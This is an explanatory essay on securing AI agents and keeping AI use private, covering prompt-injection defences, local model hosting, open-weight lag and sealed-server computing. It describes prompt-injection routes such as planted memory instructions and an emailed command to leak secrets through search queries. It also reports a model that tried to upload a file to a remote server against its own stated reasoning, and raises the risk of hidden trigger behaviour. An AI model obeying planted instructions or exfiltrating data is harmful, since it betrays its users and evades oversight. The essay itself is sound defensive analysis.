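The largest drawback may be the demand on users' patience. Debenedetti and colleagues admit that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people get tired of approval requests when they see too many. Willison points to Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. A user who is asked for approval fifty times a day will probably, sooner or later, give the one careless "yes" that an attacker needs.

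### Agents that change their plans

Xiang and colleagues propose letting agents revise their plans and policies, which again gives strangers' text some influence. One model proposes a change and a second model judges it. The second model sees only a structured description of the change, such as "replace the old billing address with this new one", not the web page or email that prompted it. For some tasks, a model could instead write a small checking program in advance. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the right cell of the right table and ignore every paragraph on the page.

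They concede that using a model as a judge rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim instead to make attacks difficult, as attacks on a careful human assistant are. This seems reasonable for an agent that fixes code on an isolated test machine, where someone can undo a mistake. It is less reassuring for an agent that millions of people use to make payments, since an attacker who finds one working trick can use it on all of them.

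*SPA* (2026) keeps the fixed plan and extends it to agents that remember things between requests. Such an agent might save an instruction that an attacker planted in a document, then obey it during a later request. SPA therefore works out the complete plan for each request before any tool runs. Saved results keep their labels, and the planner can refer to them later without reading them. This gives stronger protection than a judge does, but the agent again can't adjust its plan when it finds that the billing service has moved.

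Another successor, *AgentVisor* (2026), aims to keep the agent working after it breaks a rule. A supervisor checks whether each action suits the task, whether untrusted data influenced it and whether its details are intact. If an action fails a check, the supervisor reports the violation to the agent and gives it one chance to correct itself.

None of these designs makes a fully general agent safe. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose patterns make agents more secure by explicitly preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. It is hard to persuade companies to accept this restriction when their main selling point is an assistant that can do anything.

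The controls that phone users see are much cruder than CaMeL's. Apple's setting only lets users exclude whole apps from Siri AI. They can't let the assistant read a meeting time in a message but stop it from sending the rest of the message to anyone.

### Limiting access is one method among several

Miller and Tulloh (2016), in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, are the source of the six techniques that Peterson and colleagues later adapted for advanced AI. For an assistant that handles email, they might look like this:

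| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The user describes the task in terms that the assistant can interpret |
| Rights | The assistant can write drafts but can't send them |
| Incentives | The supplier earns no commission on what the assistant recommends |
| Static inspection | An auditor examines the program before anyone uses it |
| Monitoring and feedback | The user reads a log of the assistant's actions and corrects mistakes |
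| Trust and reputation | The user picks a supplier with a good record |

CaMeL mostly limits an assistant's rights, so it does little about an assistant that misunderstands the request or one whose supplier has trained it to favour certain shops. Monitoring can catch a pattern of bad recommendations, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent. Inspection works well for a small interpreter but badly for a large model, because nobody can read the model's parameters like ordinary code.

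Miller and Tulloh argue that the techniques work best in combination. People often take least authority to mean that a program should have exactly the access it needs, then dismiss the idea as impractical. Giving an agent exactly the access it needs can be impossible at the start of a task. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent asked to invite a new employee to the right chat channels, when her name and the list of channels are in a message the agent hasn't read yet.

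Miller and Tulloh propose a looser standard, which they call practical POLA (the principle of least authority). It allows some actions that would harm the user, but rules out those that would also benefit the agent. Suppose a travel assistant's supplier earns a commission on hotel bookings. The assistant could have access to the user's calendar, where its mistakes would waste the user's time but earn the supplier nothing. It shouldn't be able to book a hotel without approval, because the supplier could profit from a bad choice. Removing the commission would also help, but the user can limit access without the supplier's consent, though only if the user controls the system that enforces the limit.

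Dividing rights between agents helps for a similar reason. Miller and Tulloh cite Barings, a British bank, as a lesson in what happens without such a division, because it let the trader Nick Leeson both make trades and run the office that recorded them. CaMeL similarly separates its planner from its reader, so that neither can both read a stranger's text and decide what to do about it.

Limits on access can also fail if the agent persuades someone to lift them. Bostrom warned that a confined superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it, but Peterson and colleagues thought that people would not be so gullible. That is harder to believe when an agent asks its user for permission all day, because it doesn't need superhuman powers of persuasion to get one bad request approved.

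### Who writes the policy

The user seems the natural person to write an agent's security policy, because only the user knows what the request means. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a perfect model can't tell which emails are "urgent" without asking. But few people can write a security policy. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles with the permission system of Amazon's cloud. Users could describe what they want in ordinary language and let software translate it into a policy, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists reliable translation among the unsolved problems.

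*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* defines security by comparing what an agent does under attack with what it would have done without the attack. This reduces the work, because no one has to write a separate policy for each task. The definition covers what an attacker may add, but it doesn't protect users from an assistant that gives their data to its supplier in normal operation, because the assistant would do that without an attack too.

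An employer can pay someone to write the policy that limits what its AI assistants may do. A hospital, for example, could forbid its staff's assistants to send patient records outside the hospital, and decide whether a coding agent may install software that a stranger recommends. But whoever administers those assistants may also be able to read everything they have seen, so a nurse who uses one to write to her union would have good reason to ask who can open its logs.

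In practice the supplier sets most of the policy, because most people keep the default settings. Willison hopes for well-chosen defaults with a clear interface, which would protect many more people than a system each user has to configure. But the supplier may gain from defaults that collect more data. The supplier also decides what outsiders can find out. Signal's developers spent months investigating what Android and iOS do with data from apps, because public documentation was inadequate.

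Signal wants app developers to be able to limit agents too, and has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for a documented way to keep agents out of an app's screen, files and notifications. Tiwari and Whittaker would bar agents by default from apps that developers mark as sensitive, but let users override this. Signal also wants tools to restrict agents from companies other than the platform maker, such as Meta's Muse, which can read apps through permissions meant for accessibility software. However, if a platform maker limited only these outside agents, its own assistant would become harder to replace. Apple's Siri AI already relies on a version of Google's Gemini, according to Realtid, so Google supplies the models behind the built-in assistants on iPhones and many Android phones.

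The supplier, the employer, the app developer and the user could each add limits that the others could not remove, as with the restrictions on a macaroon. But a blind user may need a screen reader in an app whose developer has blocked it, so some limits would need exceptions, and someone would have to decide who could grant them. These limits also depend on the program that enforces them. On a phone, that program is part of the operating system, and the platform maker can change it with an update.

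## Running models on hardware the user controls

A company that hosts an AI model can read what its customers send, replace the model overnight, or close an account. Local inference, which means running a trained model on a machine the user controls, removes all three powers. If a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server to summarise letters, no provider sees the letters, and the model changes only when the hospital replaces it.

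The user has to control the machine as well as own it. Microsoft's Recall stores its database on the user's computer, but Microsoft writes the operating system and its updates. Microsoft could therefore access or change a model running on that computer, even if the model's developer could not.

### Memory and speed

Two formulas show roughly which models a machine can run and how fast:

```
memory needed (GB)  =  parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

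tokens per second   ≤  memory bandwidth (GB per second) ÷ GB read per token
```

The first formula divides by 8 because a byte has eight bits. Developers often publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 35 billion of them needs 70 GB. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values. For a group of parameters between −0.8 and 0.7, the values might be spaced 0.1 apart, so the file would store 0.234 as 0.2. This rounding makes the model's answers somewhat worse, but four-bit parameters for the same model take up 17.5 GB.

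| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 122 billion parameters | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| 2.4 trillion parameters | 4,800 GB | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB |

The machine also needs working memory, mainly to store intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. A 24 GB graphics card has 6.5 GB left for this after loading the 35-billion-parameter model at four bits, so a very long document may not fit.

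The second formula gives an upper limit on speed. To produce a token, the processor has to fetch every parameter it uses from memory, and for a single user it usually spends longer fetching than calculating. A machine that reads 500 GB per second and has to read all 17.5 GB for each token can produce at most about 29 tokens per second. At 16 bits the limit would be about 7, so quantisation makes a model faster as well as smaller.

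A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its parameters for each token. Much of the model consists of blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses about 3 billion parameters per token, or 1.5 GB at four bits per parameter. This raises the limit on the same machine to 333 tokens per second, although real speeds are well below that because the machine also has to read its working memory and do the calculations.

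This design saves time but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them at a time, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). At four bits per parameter, generating each token requires reading 47.5 GB, so the example machine could produce about ten tokens per second. But it would need 1,200 GB of memory to hold the model, about fifty times what a 24 GB graphics card has.

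### Buterin's laptop

Vitalik Buterin describes a working system in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026). He tried two sizes of Qwen3.5 on three machines, two of which have 128 GB of memory. On one of those two, an AMD laptop, the main and graphics processors share that memory.

| Machine | Memory | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
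| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 graphics | 24 GB | 90 tokens per second | Does not run |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

These results are consistent with the formulas. The smaller model fits into 24 GB only with fewer than five and a half bits per parameter, and the larger one needs 61 GB even at four bits. At four bits, generating 90 tokens per second with the smaller model requires reading 135 GB per second, because its mixture-of-experts design uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with 1,575 GB per second if it used all of them. Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens per second too annoying to use, which rules out the larger model on all three machines.

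The model runs inside llama-server, a background program that answers requests from other software on the same computer. Programs written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can generally send their requests to it instead, so a user can change models without changing everything else. An agent program called pi lets the model use tools, and pi itself runs in a sandbox:

```
Inside the sandbox                Outside the sandbox

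files in one folder
       |
   agent (pi) ------------------> llama-server (the model)
       |
       +----- port 6000 --------> messaging program
                                     read messages:   allowed
                                     send to himself: allowed
                                     send to others:  ask Buterin
```

Buterin makes the sandbox with a Linux tool called bubblewrap. He runs a short command in a folder, and any program he then starts can see only that folder and whatever else he has listed. He also decides which ports (numbered connection points through which programs exchange data) the program can use. This comes close to least authority on an ordinary operating system.

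Port 6000 connects to a program that Buterin wrote to handle his email and Signal messages. The agent can read messages and send notes to Buterin without his approval. To write to anyone else, it needs him to approve the message, which a window shows him first. This is attenuation, since the agent has weaker access to the mailbox than Buterin does. In a test, he asked the agent to send an email that looked like a scam. The model refused at first and on the second attempt advised him to reconsider, but he keeps the approval step because a cleverer attack might fool the model.

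He proposes a similar rule for cryptocurrency wallets, in which the agent could spend up to $100 a day without asking. For riskier actions, both the person and the model would have to agree, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

Buterin warns readers not to copy his tools "and assume that they are secure", and calls the post a starting point for others. His setup has some gaps. Search queries need no approval, so if an agent can both read his mail and use a search engine, an attacker could email it instructions to put a secret into a query. As a future improvement, Buterin suggests letting only models without internet access see private messages. The sandbox also relies on the Linux kernel, which contains a lot of unverified code. Running an agent locally does not by itself make it safe. He quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the add-on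 "skills" they had seen for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

The small model is also much less capable than the best hosted ones. It wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt. But when Buterin asked it for an unusual piece of cryptographic code, it kept making mistakes, so he sent the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it at once. The small model also calculated the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km.

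He finds that laptops much weaker than his can already transcribe, summarise and translate well. Specialised models help with such tasks. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes an Nvidia model that transcribes calls in 40 languages on a single graphics processor, so a bank can keep its customers' recordings in-house. A hospital could do the same with doctors' dictation, though it might still need a hosted model for harder work.

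For people who can't afford such a laptop, Buterin recommends buying a machine with friends and connecting to it remotely. This takes power from the AI company, but whoever administers the shared machine can probably read what the others ask it. (The skill that all of this demands is a separate obstacle.)

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It found that open-weight models lagged by four months on average, up from three months in its study of January 2023 to October 2025. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

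The four-month figure uses a lenient standard, which counts an open model as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good as the closed one. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

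Newer comparisons give similar results. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. At the pace closed models are improving, that lag means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can.

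Open models probably lag further behind closed ones in hacking and computer defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a lag of four to seven months for an earlier model, shorter than the institute had measured before. A hospital that uses an open model to search its own code for flaws could therefore be half a year behind an attacker who has the newest closed one. Critics of open weights point out that open models help attackers too. One open model turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

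These figures describe the best open models, which are mostly far too large for a laptop. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Buterin's model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, fits this pattern. A hosted version scored 144.9 on Epoch's index in February 2026, with a wide margin of error, while OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 scored 147.3. So the small model was at least ten months behind, and the four-bit version on a laptop may be slightly worse.

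### What a comparable machine costs

A machine that can run an open model close to the frontier costs about $250,000, or $50,000 a year if it lasts five years, according to the newsletter *Conversations-32*. The newsletter compares this with $2,400 a year for Claude Max 20x, one of Anthropic's subscriptions, which makes the local machine about 21 times as expensive before electricity and maintenance. Its author discloses that he sells access to hosted models, and he gives no breakdown of the $250,000.

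His memory requirement of 500 to 2,000 GB is plausible, because by the first formula a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at four bits per parameter and 2,000 GB at sixteen. But he puts the largest models at a trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max has more than twice that. The cheaper machine he mentions, with 512 GB of memory, couldn't hold Qwen3.8-Max even at four bits.

Alibaba's prices provide a check that doesn't depend on the newsletter's estimate of the hardware cost. If one person keeps a machine generating 50 tokens per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, it produces 360 million tokens a year. Zhang gives the overseas price of Qwen3.8-Max as $6 per million tokens written and $2 per million read, so Alibaba would charge $2,160 for the writing. If the model also reads ten tokens for each one it writes, the reading adds $7,200, for a total of about $9,400 a year.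 To match that, a local machine that lasts five years would have to cost less than $47,000, even with free electricity. The newsletter is probably right that individuals pay far more to run the largest models locally, even if its figure for the hardware is several times too high.

Hosting is cheaper mainly because customers share the machines. A data centre can use each block of parameters it reads from memory for many customers' tokens at once, whereas a home user's machine reads 47.5 GB to produce a single token and sits idle at night. An organisation can also share a machine among its users. At the newsletter's prices, a hospital that replaced 21 subscriptions with one machine would spend no more than before, provided the machine could serve that many heavy users.

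A $4,000 laptop that lasts four years costs $1,000 a year, less than a Claude Max 20x subscription, but the model it runs can't do some of the work that Claude can.

Open weights can reduce a provider's power even over people who never run a model themselves. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. The company planned to publish the model's weights so that other companies could host it. A town council that disliked one host's prices could then rent the same model from another, though each host could read what the council sent it unless a separate safeguard prevented this.

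### Who supplies the weights

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so most people who run models locally depend on a handful of publishers, many of them Chinese. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* cites a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads. National projects also depend on Chinese models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on a DeepSeek model, and that Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

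Any of these publishers can keep its next model closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, after releasing those of earlier flagships. Publishers also decide what a model can do. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing the weights.

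Governments can influence these decisions. In October 2026 China proposed restricting the export of model weights if the model was trained on "important data" and either has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best on measures such as performance. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined licensing for other open-source exports. The rules might therefore change little for people who download models, but officials would have a say in each new release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must register exports of the listed technologies even while the draft is under discussion.

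A complete halt to open releases is less likely because the publishers are spread across several countries. Amazon and the French company Mistral have released large models, and Meta, which kept its Muse Spark closed at its launch in April, has since published an open-weight version. *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*, in The Indian Express, calls this an attempt to regain lost ground. But companies that open their models for commercial reasons can stop for the same reasons. If all of them stopped, the hospital's model would still summarise letters as well as before, but the gap between it and closed models would grow. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, which would make it about twenty times longer after two years.

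### Behaviour that nobody can find

Open weights don't reveal what a developer trained the model to do. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Some developers do publish more, such as the Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Even with all the data, reading through it would be an enormous task. One of the threats Buterin lists is hidden behaviour that a trigger activates.

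In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere asked a small open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had ruled out using tools. Cohere sells competing models, and critics objected that its follow-up tests steered the model towards this behaviour. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought the behaviour was probably a by-product of training. If Alibaba's training exercises routinely saved files on the company's servers, the model could have learned to do the same.

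That explanation seems more likely than espionage because the file held only placeholder text, but nobody has proved it. Cohere argues that no one outside the company that trained the model can tell which explanation is right, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). The attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a hospital that tested 10,000 actions would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt, while a service that handles ten million actions a week could have a hundred in that time. Ordinary testing might never reveal behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers.

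Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection, so the upload failed regardless of what caused the attempt. A hospital can confine a summarising model in the same way with little loss of function, because the model doesn't need a connection. An agent that books appointments with other clinics needs one, so the hospital has to limit which addresses it can reach and what it can send to them. Confinement can't stop a model from slanting its summaries.

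The hospital still has to buy its chips from a few makers. Nvidia or AMD made the processor that runs the model in each of Buterin's machines, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. These companies can't easily disable an ordinary graphics card they have already sold, so the hospital depends on them less than it would on a subscription service. That dependence becomes more serious when the hospital needs a bigger machine for next year's models and has to compete with the large cloud companies for the same chips.

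## Using remote models without exposing data

A hospital that can't afford a machine to run the largest models has to send its letters to someone else's computers, which must decrypt the letters before a model can process them. The hospital then normally depends on the operator's promise not to read or keep the letters. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why such promises are weak even when the operator is honest. A software update may accidentally start logging requests, an engineer repairing a fault may copy customers' data, and outsiders can't check which software the server is running.

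One remedy is to run the model on a server that prevents its operator from seeing the data being processed. A server can also compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, but this is still far too slow for large models.

### Sealed servers and signed statements

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts this area's memory, so an administrator who reads it sees only scrambled data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes this as separating the party that runs a chip, such as a cloud company, from the party that secures it.

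A sealed server is no improvement if the program inside it sends a copy of every letter to the operator. The customer therefore needs remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, checkable from afar. The chip contains a private signing key, and its maker vouches for the matching public key. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The software also creates its own pair of encryption keys. The chip then signs both:

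```
statement = sign(chip's private key,
                 software's fingerprint + software's public key)
```

The customer's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts the request with the public key in the statement. Only the program with that fingerprint has the private key to decrypt it.

### One request through Private Cloud Compute

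Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It seals the whole server instead of one area of a processor. Apple left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use, and the server can send out only the logs and measurements that Apple specified in advance.

Suppose a doctor asks her phone to summarise a long letter, and the phone needs Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to do it. Apple has already published the fingerprint of the server software in a public log, from which it can't remove an entry without detection. The phone contacts Apple through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers the phone a small group of servers. The phone checks their attestations against the log and encrypts the letter so that only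 servers that pass can read it. One of them decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. The server also replaces its storage encryption keys with new random ones at every restart, so any data left in storage becomes unreadable.

| | Phone's internet address | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Visible | Encrypted |
| Apple's load balancer | Hidden | Encrypted |
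| PCC server | Hidden | Readable until the server has answered |

The phone also has to show that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. For this Apple uses blind signatures, based on a system called RSA that calculates with remainders. In a toy version, every result is the remainder after division by 33. Apple signs a number by raising it to the secret power 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it. The phone chooses a token, 5, and hides it with a random number, 2:

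```
phone hides the token:       5 × 2³ = 40     remainder 7
Apple signs what it gets:    7⁷              remainder 28
phone removes the 2:         28 ÷ 2 = 14
anyone checks the result:    14³ = 2,744     remainder 5
```

Apple received 7 and returned 28, but the phone later presents 5 and 14. Apple can confirm that 14 is its signature on 5, but it can't tell which phone it gave that signature to, because another phone's request would have produced the same pair with a different random number. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

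The anonymity also limits what an attacker gains from one compromised server. Suppose an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers, and each phone encrypts its request for ten of them chosen at random. The attacker could decrypt at most about 1% of requests and couldn't choose whose requests they were. To use a doctor's internet address to direct her letters to that server, the attacker would also have to compromise the relay and the load balancer.

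Apple promised to publish each version of the software within 90 days of its entry in the log, so a faulty or malicious version could process letters for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. The log leaves permanent evidence, which should deter a company that sells privacy, but it can't undo a leak.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the security company's researchers used the research environment Apple gives to outsiders to find a flaw in Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The flaw could let an attacker take control of files on a PCC server and undermine its privacy guarantees. Apple paid the researcher $150,000 for finding it.

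 Attestation could not have exposed the flaw, because a server with the flawed software was running exactly what Apple had published.

### What outsiders can check elsewhere

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system with outside relays, anonymous tokens and sealed servers. Google publishes the fingerprints of its server programs, while Apple publishes the programs themselves. An auditor who has examined a program can use its fingerprint to confirm that Google is running it, but nobody else can learn from the fingerprint what the program does. At launch, Google only planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

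Google commissioned an audit from the security company NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days on it. The auditors' summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), explains that a central Google program decides which servers are genuine. Google could make that program approve a modified server that copies users' data elsewhere. The design should stop a rogue administrator from doing this alone, but not Google "as a whole organization". The auditors consider this risk unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware can always build a leak into it.

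The same argument applies to Apple, because it designs the chips, signs the server software and writes the iPhone's updates. An update could make the phone skip its checks. Researchers might notice, but they would have to examine the phone's software as well as the public log.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation of components that could leak users' data relies on at least two independent hardware vendors. One dishonest vendor should therefore not be able to fake the attestation. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google machines it uses. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that these protections were incomplete at the announcement and that Apple planned to add the rest during testing. A month later,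 Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple had begun telling users which features send data to Google.

Meta built its own system for WhatsApp using AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) summarises a public audit of the system. Before launch, the auditors found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, and Meta fixed them all. They warn that anything the fingerprint leaves out can become a weakness. For example, if it covers a program but not its settings, an operator could switch on logging without changing the fingerprint.

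Meta has used the system since May 2026 for Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI without leaving a record on its servers. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* (2026) notes that Meta also published a technical paper on the design. But the sealed servers send web searches to outside search companies. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) reports that Meta limits each search to 100 characters and separates it from the user's identity. A search that short can still contain sensitive information, such as a person's name and diagnosis.

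Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, objects that nobody can investigate harmful advice if no record of it exists. Users could partly solve this by keeping their own copies, but messages in Incognito Chat disappear by default.

Other critics doubt the hardware can keep out its operator at all. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, by dkg, argues that confidential computing is a shaky defence against a company as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in a private chat should run it locally. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also find AI that runs entirely on the user's device less worrying, in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*.

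### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University gave these critics strong evidence with an attack called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker must also have compromised the server's kernel, according to Schneier on Security.

A remote hacker would struggle to get both kinds of access, but a data centre operator already has them. *TEE.fail* notes that TEEs are supposed to protect customers even from attackers in that position. A court or government that seized the server could also get this access.

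The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs, including the keys that sign attestations, on fully updated machines. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on machines with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. With the stolen keys, the researchers could also run AI workloads outside a TEE while passing Nvidia's checks for its graphics processors. A hospital could therefore carry out every check correctly and still send its letters to a server whose operator can read them.

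Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue a fix, so operators have to protect the machines in other ways. Apple takes detailed images of the parts of its own PCC servers, fits tamper switches, and has an outside observer watch the checks when servers reach the data centre. TEE.fail didn't target Apple's chips, but Apple's servers at Google depend partly on the Intel and Nvidia technology it broke. Apple says it doesn't rely on that technology alone, and requiring two vendors should make a single stolen key less useful.

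Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a software attack that defeated one of the protections in AMD's TEE in 2023, and two attacks on Intel's in 2024. Buterin concludes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* that TEEs fall well short of cryptographic security but still greatly reduce what leaks, if users check the attestations on their own machines. That seems right for a hospital that would otherwise use an ordinary cloud service, but it is less reassuring for a dissident whose adversary can enter the data centre.

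### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a sealed server, because the server never decrypts the request. For example, using RSA with remainders after division by 33, as before, a hospital encrypts 2 as 2³ = 8 and 3 as 3³ = 27. The server multiplies 8 by 27 and gets 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. The hospital raises 18 to its secret power 7 and takes the remainder, which is 6, the product of 2 and 3.

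This simple form of RSA can only multiply encrypted numbers, and numbers this small are easy to guess. Fully homomorphic encryption can also add them, and addition and multiplication together are enough to build any calculation, including those in a language model. However, each step takes far more computation on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones.

Secure multi-party computation divides data among several companies. Suppose a hospital wants to multiply a secret 7 by 3, keeping only the last two digits of every result. It splits 7 into two random-looking shares, 52 and 55, which add up to 107, leaving 7. It sends one share to each of two companies. Each company triples its share, giving 56 and 65. The hospital adds these to get 121, leaving 21. Neither company could work out the 7 from its own share.

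Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the companies have to exchange messages, and a language model performs an enormous number of multiplications. The companies must also be independent. If both rent servers from the same cloud provider, that provider may be able to collect both shares.

Anderson and colleagues judge fully homomorphic encryption to be many orders of magnitude too slow for AI, and multi-party computation to be infeasible in practice. These are expert judgements, not measurements. They note that these techniques can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Even a thousandfold slowdown would make a ten-second answer take almost three hours.

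Buterin argues that anyone who can afford to run a model remotely under homomorphic encryption can, for now, afford to run the same model at home. The encryption might still help with a small model whose owner refuses to publish the weights, but it doesn't yet give a hospital access to a model too large for its own machines.

### Paying without an account

A provider that can't read a request may still learn a lot from who sent it and when. Payment usually reveals the sender, because customers log in to an account linked to a bank card. Blind signatures can prevent this. A hospital could buy 1,000 payment tokens, have the provider sign them without seeing them, and spend one on each request. The provider would know that the hospital had bought 1,000 tokens, but not which requests it had paid for.

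Buterin and a co-author propose a related system called ZK-API. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the provider could verify that a request was valid without learning who sent it or whether the same person sent the previous one. Users would connect through a mixnet, a network of relays that makes it hard to match messages to senders. A project called OpenAnonymity is building something similar.

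The text of a request can still identify its sender even without a name, as a letter about a patient with a rare disease might. Buterin suggests having a small local model remove private details before it passes a question to a stronger remote one. But the small model has to recognise those details, and the remote model may need some of them to answer well.

Anonymity also makes it harder for a provider to ban somebody who keeps asking for help with a biological weapon. ZK-API includes financial penalties for abusive requests, and Buterin suggests that another AI model, agreed on in advance, could judge disputes. These penalties may discourage spam but are unlikely to stop someone planning an epidemic.

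Hiding who sent each request makes it hard for the provider to raise the price or slant the answers for a particular customer. The provider can still refuse to sell that customer tokens.

### What the operator still controls

A sealed server keeps a letter private even if the model inside slants its summary towards one drug company's products. The operator chooses the model and its instructions, sets the price, and decides who may use it. In Google's system, a program inside the sealed servers checks the model's answers against Google's policies before users see them. Google can therefore control which answers users receive even when no employee can read the conversation.

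WhatsApp's customer-support chatbot, which is separate from Incognito Chat, shows how an operator might use this control. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the privacy company Redact found hidden chatbot instructions in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, including one not to recommend that users with a complaint contact a data-protection authority. Meta replied that it wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. The same instructions would work in a sealed server, and users might never find out unless the operator had to publish them.

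The operator can also withdraw these privacy protections. Five days before launching Incognito Chat, Meta removed the option of end-to-end encryption from Instagram direct messages, citing low use.

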